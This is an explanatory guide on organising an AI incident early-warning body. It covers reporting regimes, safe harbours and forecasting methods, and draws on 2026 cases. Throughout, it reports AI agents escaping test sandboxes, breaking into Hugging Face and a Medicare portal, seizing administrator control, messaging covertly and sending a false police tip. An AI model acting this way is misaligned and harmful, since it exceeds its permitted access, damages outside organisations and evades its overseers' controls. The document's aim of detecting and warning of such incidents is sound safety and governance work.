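# How to organise a body that gives early warning of AI incidents

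## What an AI early-warning body does

An AI early-warning body looks for signs of serious AI incidents, judges how likely those incidents are, and warns the people who can do something about them. Broadly, an AI incident is an event in which the development, testing or use of an AI system causes harm or breaches the limits people have set for it. Weather services, earthquake agencies and famine monitors have done comparable work for decades. AI has no mature body of this kind, but two incidents at OpenAI in 2026 show fairly exactly what the job involves. Both involved agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser, without a person approving each step.

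### Hugging Face, July 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into part of the production systems of Hugging Face, which runs a large public site for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking ability in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment that should have kept them off the open internet. The agents escaped and looked for the answers to the test. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August.

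Hugging Face noticed the intrusion within days and went public on 16 July. The company wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, that it had gone to law enforcement, and that it did not know which model was behind the attack. OpenAI did not know either, and on 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attacker had touched its data. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged odd activity inside OpenAI's own systems, and the next day investigators connected that activity to the attack. OpenAI thus learned that it was responsible four days after Hugging Face had made the attack public. It told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July.

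OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks before the Hugging Face breach (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an internal service as a message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a hacking test, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the same internal service. They took it offline and applied fixes, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand its significance. By 8 July agents were on the internet again. OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

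### Medicare, June 2026

The Medicare incident was the second to come to light, although it happened first. Services Australia, the agency that runs Australia's public health insurance scheme, Medicare, also kept a website of Medicare statistics for researchers. On 18 June in the United States (early on 19 June in Canberra), an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending got past the site's blocks and into its non-public files. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records.

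The government later tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that show who learned of this and when. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out the sequence day by day. OpenAI had the incident on record by 12 August, from a review of past runs that it began because of Hugging Face. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia at an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and staff there saw the email about 36 hours later. By 15 September they had confirmed the weakness, told the Australian Signals Directorate (the national cyber-intelligence agency) and taken the portal offline. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard on 19 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 24 September, Australian time, as SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported.

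The announcement came 97 days after the breach. It took 54 days for OpenAI to have the breach on record, 29 more for OpenAI to send the email, and another 14 for the announcement to follow. During those last 14 days, a minister's aide asked the head of cybersecurity at Services Australia whether he had brought in the AI Safety Institute, and suggested doing it soon, "as we will get asked when they were advised". He had not; the effort so far had gone into verifying and fixing the problem. It seems nobody had a procedure that included notifying the institute.

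Had anyone noticed the Medicare access in June, it would have been useful evidence about the July incident, because an agent from the same company had just entered an outside organisation's systems during internal training and testing. OpenAI discovered the access only when it looked back after the July incident.

Long gaps also occur in other cases. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October.

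### From signal to review

A warning that works passes through eight steps, and each of them can fail by itself.

The body's work starts with a *signal*, which is any observation that changes the estimated chance of an incident. Someone may suspect that something is wrong because of activity logs, test results, a press story or an engineer who notices something puzzling. Automated monitoring does not catch everything. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

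A *report* records the suspicion, including what happened, when, to whom and involving which system, and gets it to somebody who can compare it with others. OpenAI's team had its signal in May, but the people running incident response still didn't have it in July. The Medicare email was a report, but it arrived late and in the wrong inbox. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had learned it is better to inform people even when it has only partial information (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026).

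*Assessment* means judging from reports whether an incident is real, how bad it is, and what else it might be connected to. Services Australia marked the Medicare incident as "low" in impact. That was a fair description of the damage, but it was little help in predicting what such agents would do next, which an early-warning body has to consider.

The body uses the assessment and the record of similar past events to make a *forecast*, a stated probability that a defined event will happen by a stated date. For example, an invented forecast from late June might give a 10% chance that an agent under test at a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models) will break into another company's systems by 31 July. A warning of "elevated risk" would not be enough, because nobody could check it afterwards. Forecasts can be checked for *calibration*, the agreement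 between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. About one in ten of the events that a forecaster gives a 10% chance should occur. A single outcome shows very little about calibration, so 10% might still have been the right probability in June even though the break-in did happen.

The next step is the *decision to warn*. The body weighs the forecast, the harm a false alarm could do, the harm silence could do, and roughly what the recipients could do with a warning. It then answers yes, no or "not yet", and preferably records who made the decision. The on-call staff at OpenAI made a similar decision on 27 June when they let the test run. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that they had a probability estimate when they made it.

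If the body decides to warn, someone has to write the *warning*, a statement to named recipients or the public that a danger is high enough to consider acting on. The writer uses the decision and the forecast to explain what may happen, how likely it is, by when, and what would help, in terms a busy security manager can use.

*Action* is up to the recipients, who ideally respond to a warning by changing something, such as pausing a test, replacing passwords or taking a portal offline. How much they can change depends on *lead time*, the time between the warning and the event. Hugging Face had no lead time, because it heard from OpenAI nine days after the intrusion began. A warning on 27 June would have given it two weeks. This example relies heavily on hindsight, since such a warning could hardly have named Hugging Face as the target. But the intruders moved through Hugging Face's systems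 over a weekend, and afterwards the company made sure that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. Two weeks would probably have been enough to make that change.

The last step is *review*, in which the body examines its whole record, including warnings that no event followed and events that came without warning, and uses it to correct the earlier steps. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, published a 91-page analysis of the Hugging Face break-in, but OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That window excluded the missed signals of May and June, which matter most for early warning, so the public depends on OpenAI's own account of them.

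### Incidents and near misses

A *near miss* is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. On 8 May, an OpenAI agent that could not open the files for a spreadsheet task tried to get round its lack of internet access, and failed. No harm followed, but anyone trying to foresee what happened in July would have wanted to know about the attempt. Industries with long experience of serious accidents routinely collect reports of near misses. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting them in AI.

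Disagreement about what to count is part of the trouble. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, includes alleged harms and near harms. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries whose definitions many governments borrow, counts only events that lead to actual harm. Legal definitions are narrower still. A "serious incident" under the EU's AI Act means death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. California's law covers a short list of "critical safety incidents", one of which, a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls, need not have hurt anyone yet. Fischer and Presta (2026) judge in *AI Goes Off Script* that no breakout so far has clearly met the threshold in the American state laws, and that the EU definition arguably leaves out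 the Hugging Face attack. A body that collected only legally defined incidents could have missed both cases above.

American federal guidance of October 2026 comes closer to what early warning needs. According to Hoefer, three agencies (the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA) define a "super intelligence control incident", using the administration's term "super intelligence". The definition covers significant actions that an agent takes without instruction and that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not they affect anyone outside the developer. A control near-miss is an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. The agencies exclude cases caused mainly by an outsider's hidden instructions. That exclusion makes sense for studying how models behave, but it is awkward for early warning because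 the company that was broken into has the same break-in to deal with either way.

### Four neighbouring jobs

An early-warning body makes claims about events that have not happened yet, and those claims are useful only if they reach someone who can still change the outcome. People easily confuse this with other work that uses the same facts. A regulator sets binding rules and punishes breaches. An accident investigator works backwards from one event to its causes. An archive keeps the record for anyone who wants to study it. Emergency responders limit damage once something has gone wrong. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of NIST slides, covers emergency response and discusses adding AI to existing federal response plans so that a failure harms critical services as little as possible.

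Still, governments and campaigners keep asking for one body to do several of these jobs, for sound reasons. The jobs draw on the same reports and the same small pool of experts. Forecasters need an archive to know how often things go wrong and investigators' findings to know which signals mattered. A company in the middle of an incident would rather fill in one form than five. CNA reported that about 400 scientists called on 13 October for an international body that would act as both a regulator, by setting containment standards, and an archive, by keeping a registry of incidents.

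Hoefer points out that a candid account of what failed, and of what engineers knew at the time, is as valuable to a prosecutor as it is to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. A company that has to report to a body that can also fine it will probably talk to its lawyers first, and each day of delay leaves less time to act on the warning.

### Are these just engineering failures?

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, is not at all worried about the recent rogue-agent incidents, according to Perfil's *Yann LeCun, un padrino que no tiene miedo*, an Argentine column about his interview with Fortune. He says OpenAI's agents did exactly what people had asked of them, and that the sandboxes were leaky and horribly designed. The columnist adds that LeCun now runs a company building a rival kind of AI. Some security practitioners sound similar. SANS Internet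 Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes the lessons about isolating code and guarding credentials as old, and the attacker's speed and autonomy as new.

If LeCun is right, the body should be smaller, do more routine work, and issue no warnings about what models are inclined to do. It would collect what security teams already collect, such as badly sealed test environments and alerts that nobody followed up. Its forecasts would depend on how well each developer contains its tests, and incidents should become rarer as containment improves. A desk inside an existing cyber agency could probably do this work.

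The evidence goes only part of the way with him. OpenAI accepts that its controls needed strengthening, and it found that the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure in the same kind of test can fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software that surround its public product. Circumstances matter a great deal, then. But OpenAI also calls the behaviour misaligned, meaning that the agents pursued something other than what their developers intended, and Axios reports that in some training runs agents earned rewards after using methods of this kind. The Medicare case suits LeCun's view less well. That agent's task was to look things up on the web, so sealing it off would have meant abandoning the task. (A better-built portal would have helped, and the portal was an old one.)

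Even a pure engineering failure can be worth a warning. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, also blames OpenAI's management rather than its agents, but Perfil's columnist notes that he draws the opposite conclusion from LeCun's, that the companies must answer for it. And an early-warning body exists to pick up things like an alert that on-call staff looked at and set aside, whatever one thinks about the agents. LeCun's objection therefore mostly affects what the body should watch and how dramatic its warnings should be. It makes sense for the body to cover breaches caused by either engineering failures or the agents' behaviour, and to record the cause separately so that people can check in a few years who was right.

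### Who does what in late 2026

The work that exists is scattered, and the steps in the middle of the chain have no settled owner.

| Step | Body | Its part |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Frontier developers | watch their own tests and largely decide what to disclose |
| Signal | AI Incident Database | gathers cases from public submissions |
| Signal | OECD AI Incidents Monitor | gathers cases from the press |
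| Report | Super Intelligence Force (White House) | is designing a process for American developers to flag incidents |
| Report | NIST, NSA and CISA | offer channels for sharing control incidents and near misses |
| Report, review | EU AI Office | receives serious-incident reports and is investigating the Hugging Face case |
| Assessment, action | Services Australia | confirmed the Medicare weakness and took the portal offline |
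| Assessment | Australian Signals Directorate | helped Services Australia to understand the incident |
| Forecast, decision to warn, message | No established body | |
| Review | METR and Redwood Research | analysed one week of the Hugging Face case at OpenAI's request |

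## How reports and other signals reach the body

Nearly all the information an early-warning body would want about AI incidents starts inside a handful of companies. Reporting laws already existed in 2026, but the public did not learn of that year's breakouts through them. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief that the research organisation GovAI published on 18 September 2026, lists the sources as AI firms' own announcements, companies that agents had broken into, independent researchers and government evaluators. A body that wants earlier news can rely on a legal duty to report, a promise of protection for people who come forward, or its own searches, each of which finds some incidents and misses others.

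### Seven design choices

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines nine American industries with long experience of reporting, including nuclear power, aviation, pesticides and healthcare. It breaks a reporting system down into seven choices, and the right-hand column below applies each one to early warning.

| Choice | Options | Effect on what the body sees |
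|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | learning from incidents, or accountability for harm | fear of a penalty makes reports later and less candid |
| Who reports, and to whom | users, victims, outsiders, companies, employees, governments | the developer can find out what its agent did, but the victim may notice first |
| Type of incident | safety, rights or security | a break-in by an agent is a safety failure for the developer and a security incident for the victim, so a system that takes one type may get half the story |
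| How far the risk got | hazard, situation, near miss, harm event | a system that waits for harm learns nothing until someone has suffered it |
| Enforcement | voluntary or mandatory | a duty reaches reluctant companies, but they may report only what it covers |
| Anonymity of the reporter | open, confidential or anonymous | the body can ring a confidential reporter with questions, but often not an anonymous one |
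| What happens afterwards | sharing, public disclosure, audit, regulatory action | people who never see a report lead to anything tend to stop sending them |

A test environment with a gap in it illustrates the options for how far the risk got. The environment itself is a hazard, and running a capable agent in it creates a situation. If the agent tries to get out and fails, that is a near miss. If it gets out and breaks into someone's servers, that is a harm event. The early stages provide most of the warning value, but they also include most of the events that nobody outside the company will ever notice.

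The choice of goal constrains most of the other design choices. Wei and Heim found that systems pursuing both learning and accountability are rare because the two goals often call for opposite designs. A voluntary channel that leads straight to a regulator does not work if potential users expect a fine. They suggest that a country wanting both may need separate systems, such as a voluntary programme for people in the industry and a complaints channel that can trigger an audit.

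An early-warning body has more use for reports meant for learning, because its forecasters need accounts of near misses and engineers' plain explanations of what their teams misunderstood. But a purely voluntary system gets reports mainly from companies that are already careful. If a careless company sends nothing, the body can't tell its silence from a good safety record. So the body also needs some mandatory reports, preferably sent to a different office that then passes on the facts. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, makes much the same distinction. It defines information sharing as a continuous exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, and incident reporting as a formal notice to a designated authority.

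Having more than one kind of reporter also helps. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that the reporting systems of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, captured 91% of collisions between aircraft and wildlife. One central system supplied most of the reports, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff alone supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7% from elsewhere. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes, including separate ones for pilots, flight attendants and technicians.

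Several organisations may witness the same AI incident. Fischer and Presta describe a case in which Google's Gemini model hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Google told the public nearly two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* had asked for comment. A reporting system that took reports from testing laboratories as well as developers could have received one from either the laboratory or Google, or from the hacked companies if they had noticed.

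### What the law makes companies report

Existing laws mostly require reports only after serious harm. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that a developer write a "national security case" for a frontier system before releasing it. Any event that weakened a claim in that case would count as an incident, even if it caused no serious harm. The table compares this proposal with the laws.

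| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | a "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | the state's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour cases, an appropriate authority such as the police |
| New York RAISE Act (from the start of 2027) | essentially the same | 72 hours | the state |
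| Illinois SB 315 (from the start of 2027) | essentially the same | 72 hours | the state |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | a "serious incident" involving one of the most powerful general-purpose models | without undue delay | the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (once the rules for high-risk systems apply) | a "serious incident" involving a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants | 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened |
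| National security case (proposal) | any event that weakens a claim in the case | 24 hours from discovery | a government agency |

No US federal law clearly requires companies to report breakouts, according to Fischer and Presta. Representative Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act is a proposal in Congress.

California's definition of a critical safety incident shows why the breakouts of 2026 mostly fell outside the state laws. SB 53 lists four kinds. Unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and loss of control of a model count only if someone is killed or injured. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" counts, but the law reserves that term for risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. The fourth kind is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, which counts only if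 it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

The agents that broke into Hugging Face injured nobody, and no one has reported damage close to a billion dollars. The remaining ground for requiring a report is deception, but a company's lawyers could spend weeks disputing whether the word "materially" applies. GovAI notes that California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold. New York and Illinois have shortened the reporting deadline but kept essentially the same definition, so their laws would probably not have covered it either.

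Even a wider definition would have shortened only part of the delay. Every legal deadline set in hours or days starts when the company learns of the incident. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it found out, so a 72-hour rule would not have made that notice any earlier. In the Medicare case, a 72-hour rule that covered the breach would have brought OpenAI's email to the Australian agency forward by about 26 days, but it would not have shortened the nearly eight weeks before OpenAI noticed the breach.

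It is also uncertain when a company must report an incident in Europe. OpenAI notified the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident, but Fischer and Presta think it unclear whether it had to. The European Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it is not binding. The AI Office found OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened its investigation, so Europe at least has an official recipient that can ask for more information.

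GovAI's brief proposes seven fixes. One would extend companies' reporting requirements to near misses, and another to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Together, these two fixes would cover the failed escape attempts and odd test runs that come before a break-in. A third is to find more reliable ways to tell whose agent did something, which neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI could do for days in July.

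The brief also recommends that governments specify which data developers must keep and require independent investigations of incidents and near misses that are serious enough. Europe's rules don't require outside investigations or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers. Under the brief's proposals, developers would have to plan how to fix failures, and someone would check that they had fixed them and share the lessons across the industry. Finally, the brief proposes piloting a *safe harbour*, a legal promise that a report made in good faith will not be used, or not fully used, against whoever made it.

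Agents run into obstacles all day, so if every blocked action counts as a near miss, the body could receive too many reports of agents that tried something once, were blocked, and moved on. The national security case offers a neater test, because a blocked action matters only if the developer had claimed that the agent would not try it. But the developer writes the case before public release, and the Hugging Face agents were still in testing. To catch that kind of incident, the proposal would need an earlier case that covers internal use.

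### Federal steps in autumn 2026

On 9 October the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force on AI, told developers to disclose incidents involving their models immediately. Anthropic had prompted this by reporting several incidents of its own. During testing, one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) printed the Force's statement in full.

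The Force's statement applies to every AI company and calls notification and repair "not optional". It asks for openness with affected organisations and the public. But it does not define an incident or set a form for reports, and Curi and colleagues point out that it does not explain what would happen to a company that kept quiet. Over a month later, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*, the administration had still not announced mandatory reporting requirements. Companies that want to stay on good terms with the White House may well comply, but an early-warning body could not treat the absence of a report as evidence that nothing happened.

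A week later, on 16 October, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which supplies much of the missing detail but is voluntary. Its ten practices run from preparation to reporting. Its definition of a "control incident" covers much more than hacking, with examples that include unauthorised messages to outsiders and unauthorised financial transactions. The visa applications and the false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police would probably both qualify, although neither comes close to meeting the definition in SB 53.

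National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises practices that ask developers to set severity criteria in advance and open a channel through which outsiders can report incidents to them. Under these practices, developers should also notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including organisations it only passed through on the way to its target, and give their security teams timelines and transcripts. Once developers have met their legal duties, they should also send details of incidents and near misses to specialist centres at NIST and the NSA. These reports should explain what the agent did without permission and why, since a forecaster can learn little about what agents will do next from a list of damaged systems.

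Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the playbook leaves victims dangerously exposed. The playbook includes notifying victims, but the practice is voluntary, so they cannot insist on it. It also does not address legal privilege, which can keep some communications with lawyers out of court. National Law Review advises companies to put investigations and after-action reports under a lawyer's direction where appropriate. This is sensible for the company, but it could keep the after-action report from an early-warning body, which would probably learn more from it than from anything else the company writes.

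Reports also depend on what a company can reconstruct. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* describes the difficulties raised at a NIST workshop in May with more than 400 participants. Conventional security monitoring may not detect an agent's unauthorised actions. An AI system can also behave differently when rerun, so an incident is difficult to reproduce, and rerunning the agent may not recover the evidence if the logs are gone. The October practices therefore call for developers to keep model versions, logs and records of the actions that their controls rejected.

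The third federal step is less certain. The Force met at the White House on 12 November. Eastland (2026), in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*, reported that officials there had urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for cyber incidents for the next 12 months, and possibly longer, so that AI companies would report critical incidents. The officials worried that existing enforcement standards might discourage companies from sharing information. Eastland's account rests on one anonymous administration official. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني* credits the same account to Bloomberg.

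Reuters, citing an administration spokesperson, gave a different account. According to its report, which CNA carried as *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, the Force discussed how critical infrastructure providers, including banks and energy firms, could disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences. Both accounts may be right, since the meeting could have covered both subjects. But a bank attacked by an agent is in a very different legal position from the company that built the agent, and until an agency publishes its terms, a developer's lawyer has very little to rely on.

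### How aviation protects people who report

A 1974 accident shows why American aviation has had a safe harbour for about fifty years. On 1 December that year, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, flew into a ridge, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same ridge. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

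The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were wary of reporting their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over them, began receiving the reports instead. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System takes reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others.

An aviation safety report goes to NASA with the sender's name on a detachable strip. Analysts read the report and may phone the sender to clarify details. They then stamp the strip with the date, return it to the sender, and remove identifying details before the report goes into a public database. If the report describes an urgent hazard, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it, but cannot order anyone to act.

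The promise to the sender has two parts. First, the FAA may not use the report itself to punish anyone, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. Second, if the FAA learns of the mistake from somebody else, it can record a violation but will waive the fine or suspension, provided the mistake was inadvertent, involved no crime or accident, and did not show that the sender was unfit to fly. The sender must also have had no violation in the previous five years and must have sent the report within ten days, as proved by the dated strip.

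The ten-day limit is very useful for early warning because it gives a worried pilot a reason to report quickly. Reducing AI companies' liability would give them a similar reason only if they had to report promptly to qualify. Under a general reduction, a company could benefit without reporting.

NASA's system cannot show how often anything happens, and any system copied from it would have the same limit. People choose whether to report, they have more reason to report mistakes that could lose them their licence, and NASA does not investigate most of the reports. Five hundred reports of a confusing runway sign show that many people found it confusing. If the number doubles the next year, the sign may have got worse, or a pilots' newsletter may have mentioned it.

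This protection is harder to offer in AI than in aviation. The waiver protects a pilot's personal licence, but an AI engineer has no licence to lose and worries more about being fired or sued for breaking a confidentiality agreement, which a regulator's waiver would not prevent. Removing names also works less well in a small industry. There are thousands of pilots, but perhaps half a dozen companies could have produced a particular agent, and colleagues would often recognise the incident from one paragraph.

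Immunity also gives developers little reason to be candid if they face little risk of punishment. Fischer and Presta explain that companies mostly bear no responsibility when their agents break out and hack, partly because the main American hacking law requires proof that the attacker acted intentionally. A safe harbour for AI would therefore probably work best alongside a real reporting duty. It should not protect deliberate concealment, much as NASA's does not cover crimes.

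Outside aviation, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already gives some protection to companies that monitor their networks and voluntarily share information about digital threats. IBTimes UK reported in November that Congress had extended the law in September with a stopgap and that it would lapse in early December. A company deciding whether to tell others about an attack by an AI agent needs to know that the protection will still apply a month later.

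### Signals that do not need the company's consent

Public archives such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's press-based monitor record incidents whether or not the developer cooperates. They are the cheapest source for a new early-warning body to start with.

Wei and Heim call such databases good first steps, but find that they lack industry support and often lack the details needed to learn from an incident. Most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society, whereas an American database of dam incidents draws on several federal programmes, professional organisations and the engineers who work on the dams. An archive built from news stories cannot include a near miss inside a test environment until somebody publishes it. It may also put events in the wrong month. A forecaster who counts by publication date would place the Medicare breach after the Hugging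 Face attack, although the breach happened first. Each entry therefore needs both the date of the event and the date of publication.

The scientists who called in October for an international registry want it to become public eventually, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. If developers and victims reported to it directly, the archives would depend less on what journalists find interesting.

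Open-source monitoring starts before there is a news story. Analysts search material that anyone can lawfully see for signs that an agent is no longer under its operator's control. These signs include transcripts posted by users of agents ignoring an order to stop, complaints from website owners about strange automated visitors, and unexplained accounts on code-sharing sites. Analysts can also run decoy servers that ordinary visitors have no reason to access, and study whatever accesses them.

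Sorting the finds takes most of the effort. An analyst has to remove duplicates and hoaxes, judge whether a person was steering the agent, and record how far it departed from its instructions. Two analysts should code a sample separately, because if they often disagree about what counts as loss of control, a trend in the totals may only reflect which analyst coded the cases. Even then, the method is biased towards failures that are funny or alarming enough to post, and it picks up little of what happens inside a laboratory. The method can still catch what companies miss. According to CNA's report on the November meeting, independent researchers discovered some of the 2026 breakouts before the developers had disclosed them.

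Whistleblowers may know things that no outside search would find, such as that a monitoring alert went unanswered or that a manager decided a near miss did not need reporting. SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a serious danger, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The protection applies to staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and to reports of breaches of the law or of specific and substantial dangers from catastrophic risk. An engineer on another team who saw agents using an internal service as a message board might not qualify on either count.

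A body should therefore offer its own confidential channel and tell the people who use it how far it can protect them. It should also avoid exposing a source when it acts on a single tip. If only four people saw an event, a warning that repeats details from the tip comes close to identifying the source. The body can instead use the tip to decide what to ask the company, and base its warning on the answers. This delays the warning, which may be acceptable for a badly run test programme but hardly for an attack in progress.

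### When recorded incidents rise

A problem with all these channels is that the number of recorded incidents depends on how hard people look. The recorded number is the true number multiplied by the share that the body detects. Suppose that 100 incidents happen in one year and the body detects 20% of them, so it records 20. The next year 120 incidents happen, but new reporting rules and more curious journalists raise detection to 50%, so it records 60.

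| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| True incidents | 100 | 120 | up 20% |
| Share detected | 20% | 50% | 2.5 times as high |
| Recorded incidents | 20 | 60 | 3 times as many |

The headline would be that AI incidents have tripled, when they have actually risen by a fifth. Recorded numbers can also hide an increase. If the true number of incidents doubles while companies become more secretive and the share of incidents detected halves, the recorded number stays flat.

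The body cannot observe *d* directly, but it can estimate it, for example by planting incidents. The October practices already tell developers to run drills and to test their monitoring systems by attacking them. If a developer stages 40 unauthorised actions and its monitors catch 20, the monitors detect about half of actions like those. Real agents' actions may be harder to detect than staged ones, so the true share could well be lower.

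Another way to estimate the total number of incidents is to compare two lists. Suppose that in the second year a separate source, such as a network of victims' security teams, records 40 incidents, of which 20 are also among the body's 60. The network has then recorded a third of the incidents that the body knows about. If it also recorded a third of all incidents, the total is 120 (60 × 40 ÷ 20), which is the true figure in the example.

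This works only if being on one list does not make an incident more likely to be on the other, and lists built from the same news stories are far from meeting that condition. If both sources had followed the same headlines and the overlap had been 30, the estimate would have been 80, well below the truth. Ecologists who estimate animal populations by trapping twice also get too low a number when some animals like the bait, because those animals are more likely to be caught both times.

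A simpler precaution is to mark every change in reporting rules on the chart of incidents, and there will be many. Curi and colleagues noted that companies' posts about misbehaving models had multiplied in the weeks before the Force's demand, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect at the beginning of 2027. Those laws are narrow, so a credible promise of limited liability could raise the number of reported incidents more than either of them.

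## How the body turns signals into probabilities

The forecasting unit has to work out a probability from signals such as a report that an agent tried to get into somebody's server. It does this in a series of small steps, most of which need only a calculator. The example below follows one question through those steps. It includes some real cases, but the probabilities and other figures are invented.

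### Writing a question that someone can settle

Forecasters cannot do much with a question like "Will AI agents cause trouble for governments next year?", because two reasonable people could look back on the year and disagree about the answer. In *Potentially great ways forecasting can improve the longterm future*, Zhang says the questions that suit outside forecasters are fairly clean, can be settled semi-objectively, and lend themselves to reasoning from how similar cases turned out.

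So the unit writes a narrower question: "Between 1 January and 31 March 2027, will an AI agent that a frontier developer (or someone working for one) is training or testing get into a government body's non-public files or systems without permission?"

Old cases are a good test of the wording. The Medicare breach counts, but the visa applications that an Anthropic model submitted do not, because the State Department said nobody had compromised its systems. The Gemini hacks don't count either, because the victims were companies, but the wording includes "or someone working for one" because those hacks happened at an outside laboratory. People could later disagree about whether a city council or a public hospital is a government body, so the unit decides now that both are.

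The closing date also has to allow for late disclosure. The public heard about the Medicare breach 97 days after it happened. If the unit settled its question on 30 April, it could easily record "no" for a quarter that had contained a breach. It therefore counts breaches that happened in the quarter and accepts evidence published up to 30 September, which means waiting half a year to score its forecast. A question about what companies *disclose* by 31 March could be settled at once, but the answer would depend partly on how quickly they disclose breaches.

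### From a base rate to a first estimate

The base rate is how often this kind of event has happened before. Suppose a search of the archives finds one more case like Medicare, also in 2026, and none in 2025. Two events in eight quarters is an average of 0.25 per quarter. If events arrive independently at a steady average rate of λ per quarter, the chance of at least one in a quarter is 1 − e^(−λ), which here is 22%.

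Using 2026 alone doubles the rate to 0.5 and gives 39%. One event fewer in that year would bring the answer back to 22%, and one more would raise it to 53%. The choice of period matters more than anything else in the calculation, and there is no correct choice. Agents in early 2025 could do much less, but four quarters is a very short record. It is also doubtful that the events are independent, because agents from one company got into both Medicare and Hugging Face within a month. The unit settles on 30% and records its reasons.

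Forecasters then account for new signals, usually by working with odds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 30% chance is odds of 0.43. For each signal, forecasters multiply the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the signal if a breach is coming divided by the probability of seeing it if not.

In December a developer reports that an agent under test tried and failed to get into a city's tax database. The unit guesses that it would hear of such a near miss before 60% of the quarters with a breach and before 30% of the others. The ratio of these is 2, which raises the odds to 0.86 and the probability to 46%. A week later two large developers announce that they will keep their tests off the open internet until April. The unit gives this a ratio of 0.6, which lowers the odds to 0.51 and the probability to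 34%.

Those ratios are judgements, because there are too few past quarters to measure them. Writing them down is useful mainly because a colleague can then point out which one looks wrong. Multiplying the ratios assumes that the signals are independent. If the developers acted because of the near miss, the unit should instead estimate how likely the two events are together. Similarly, ten articles about the same near miss should count as one signal.

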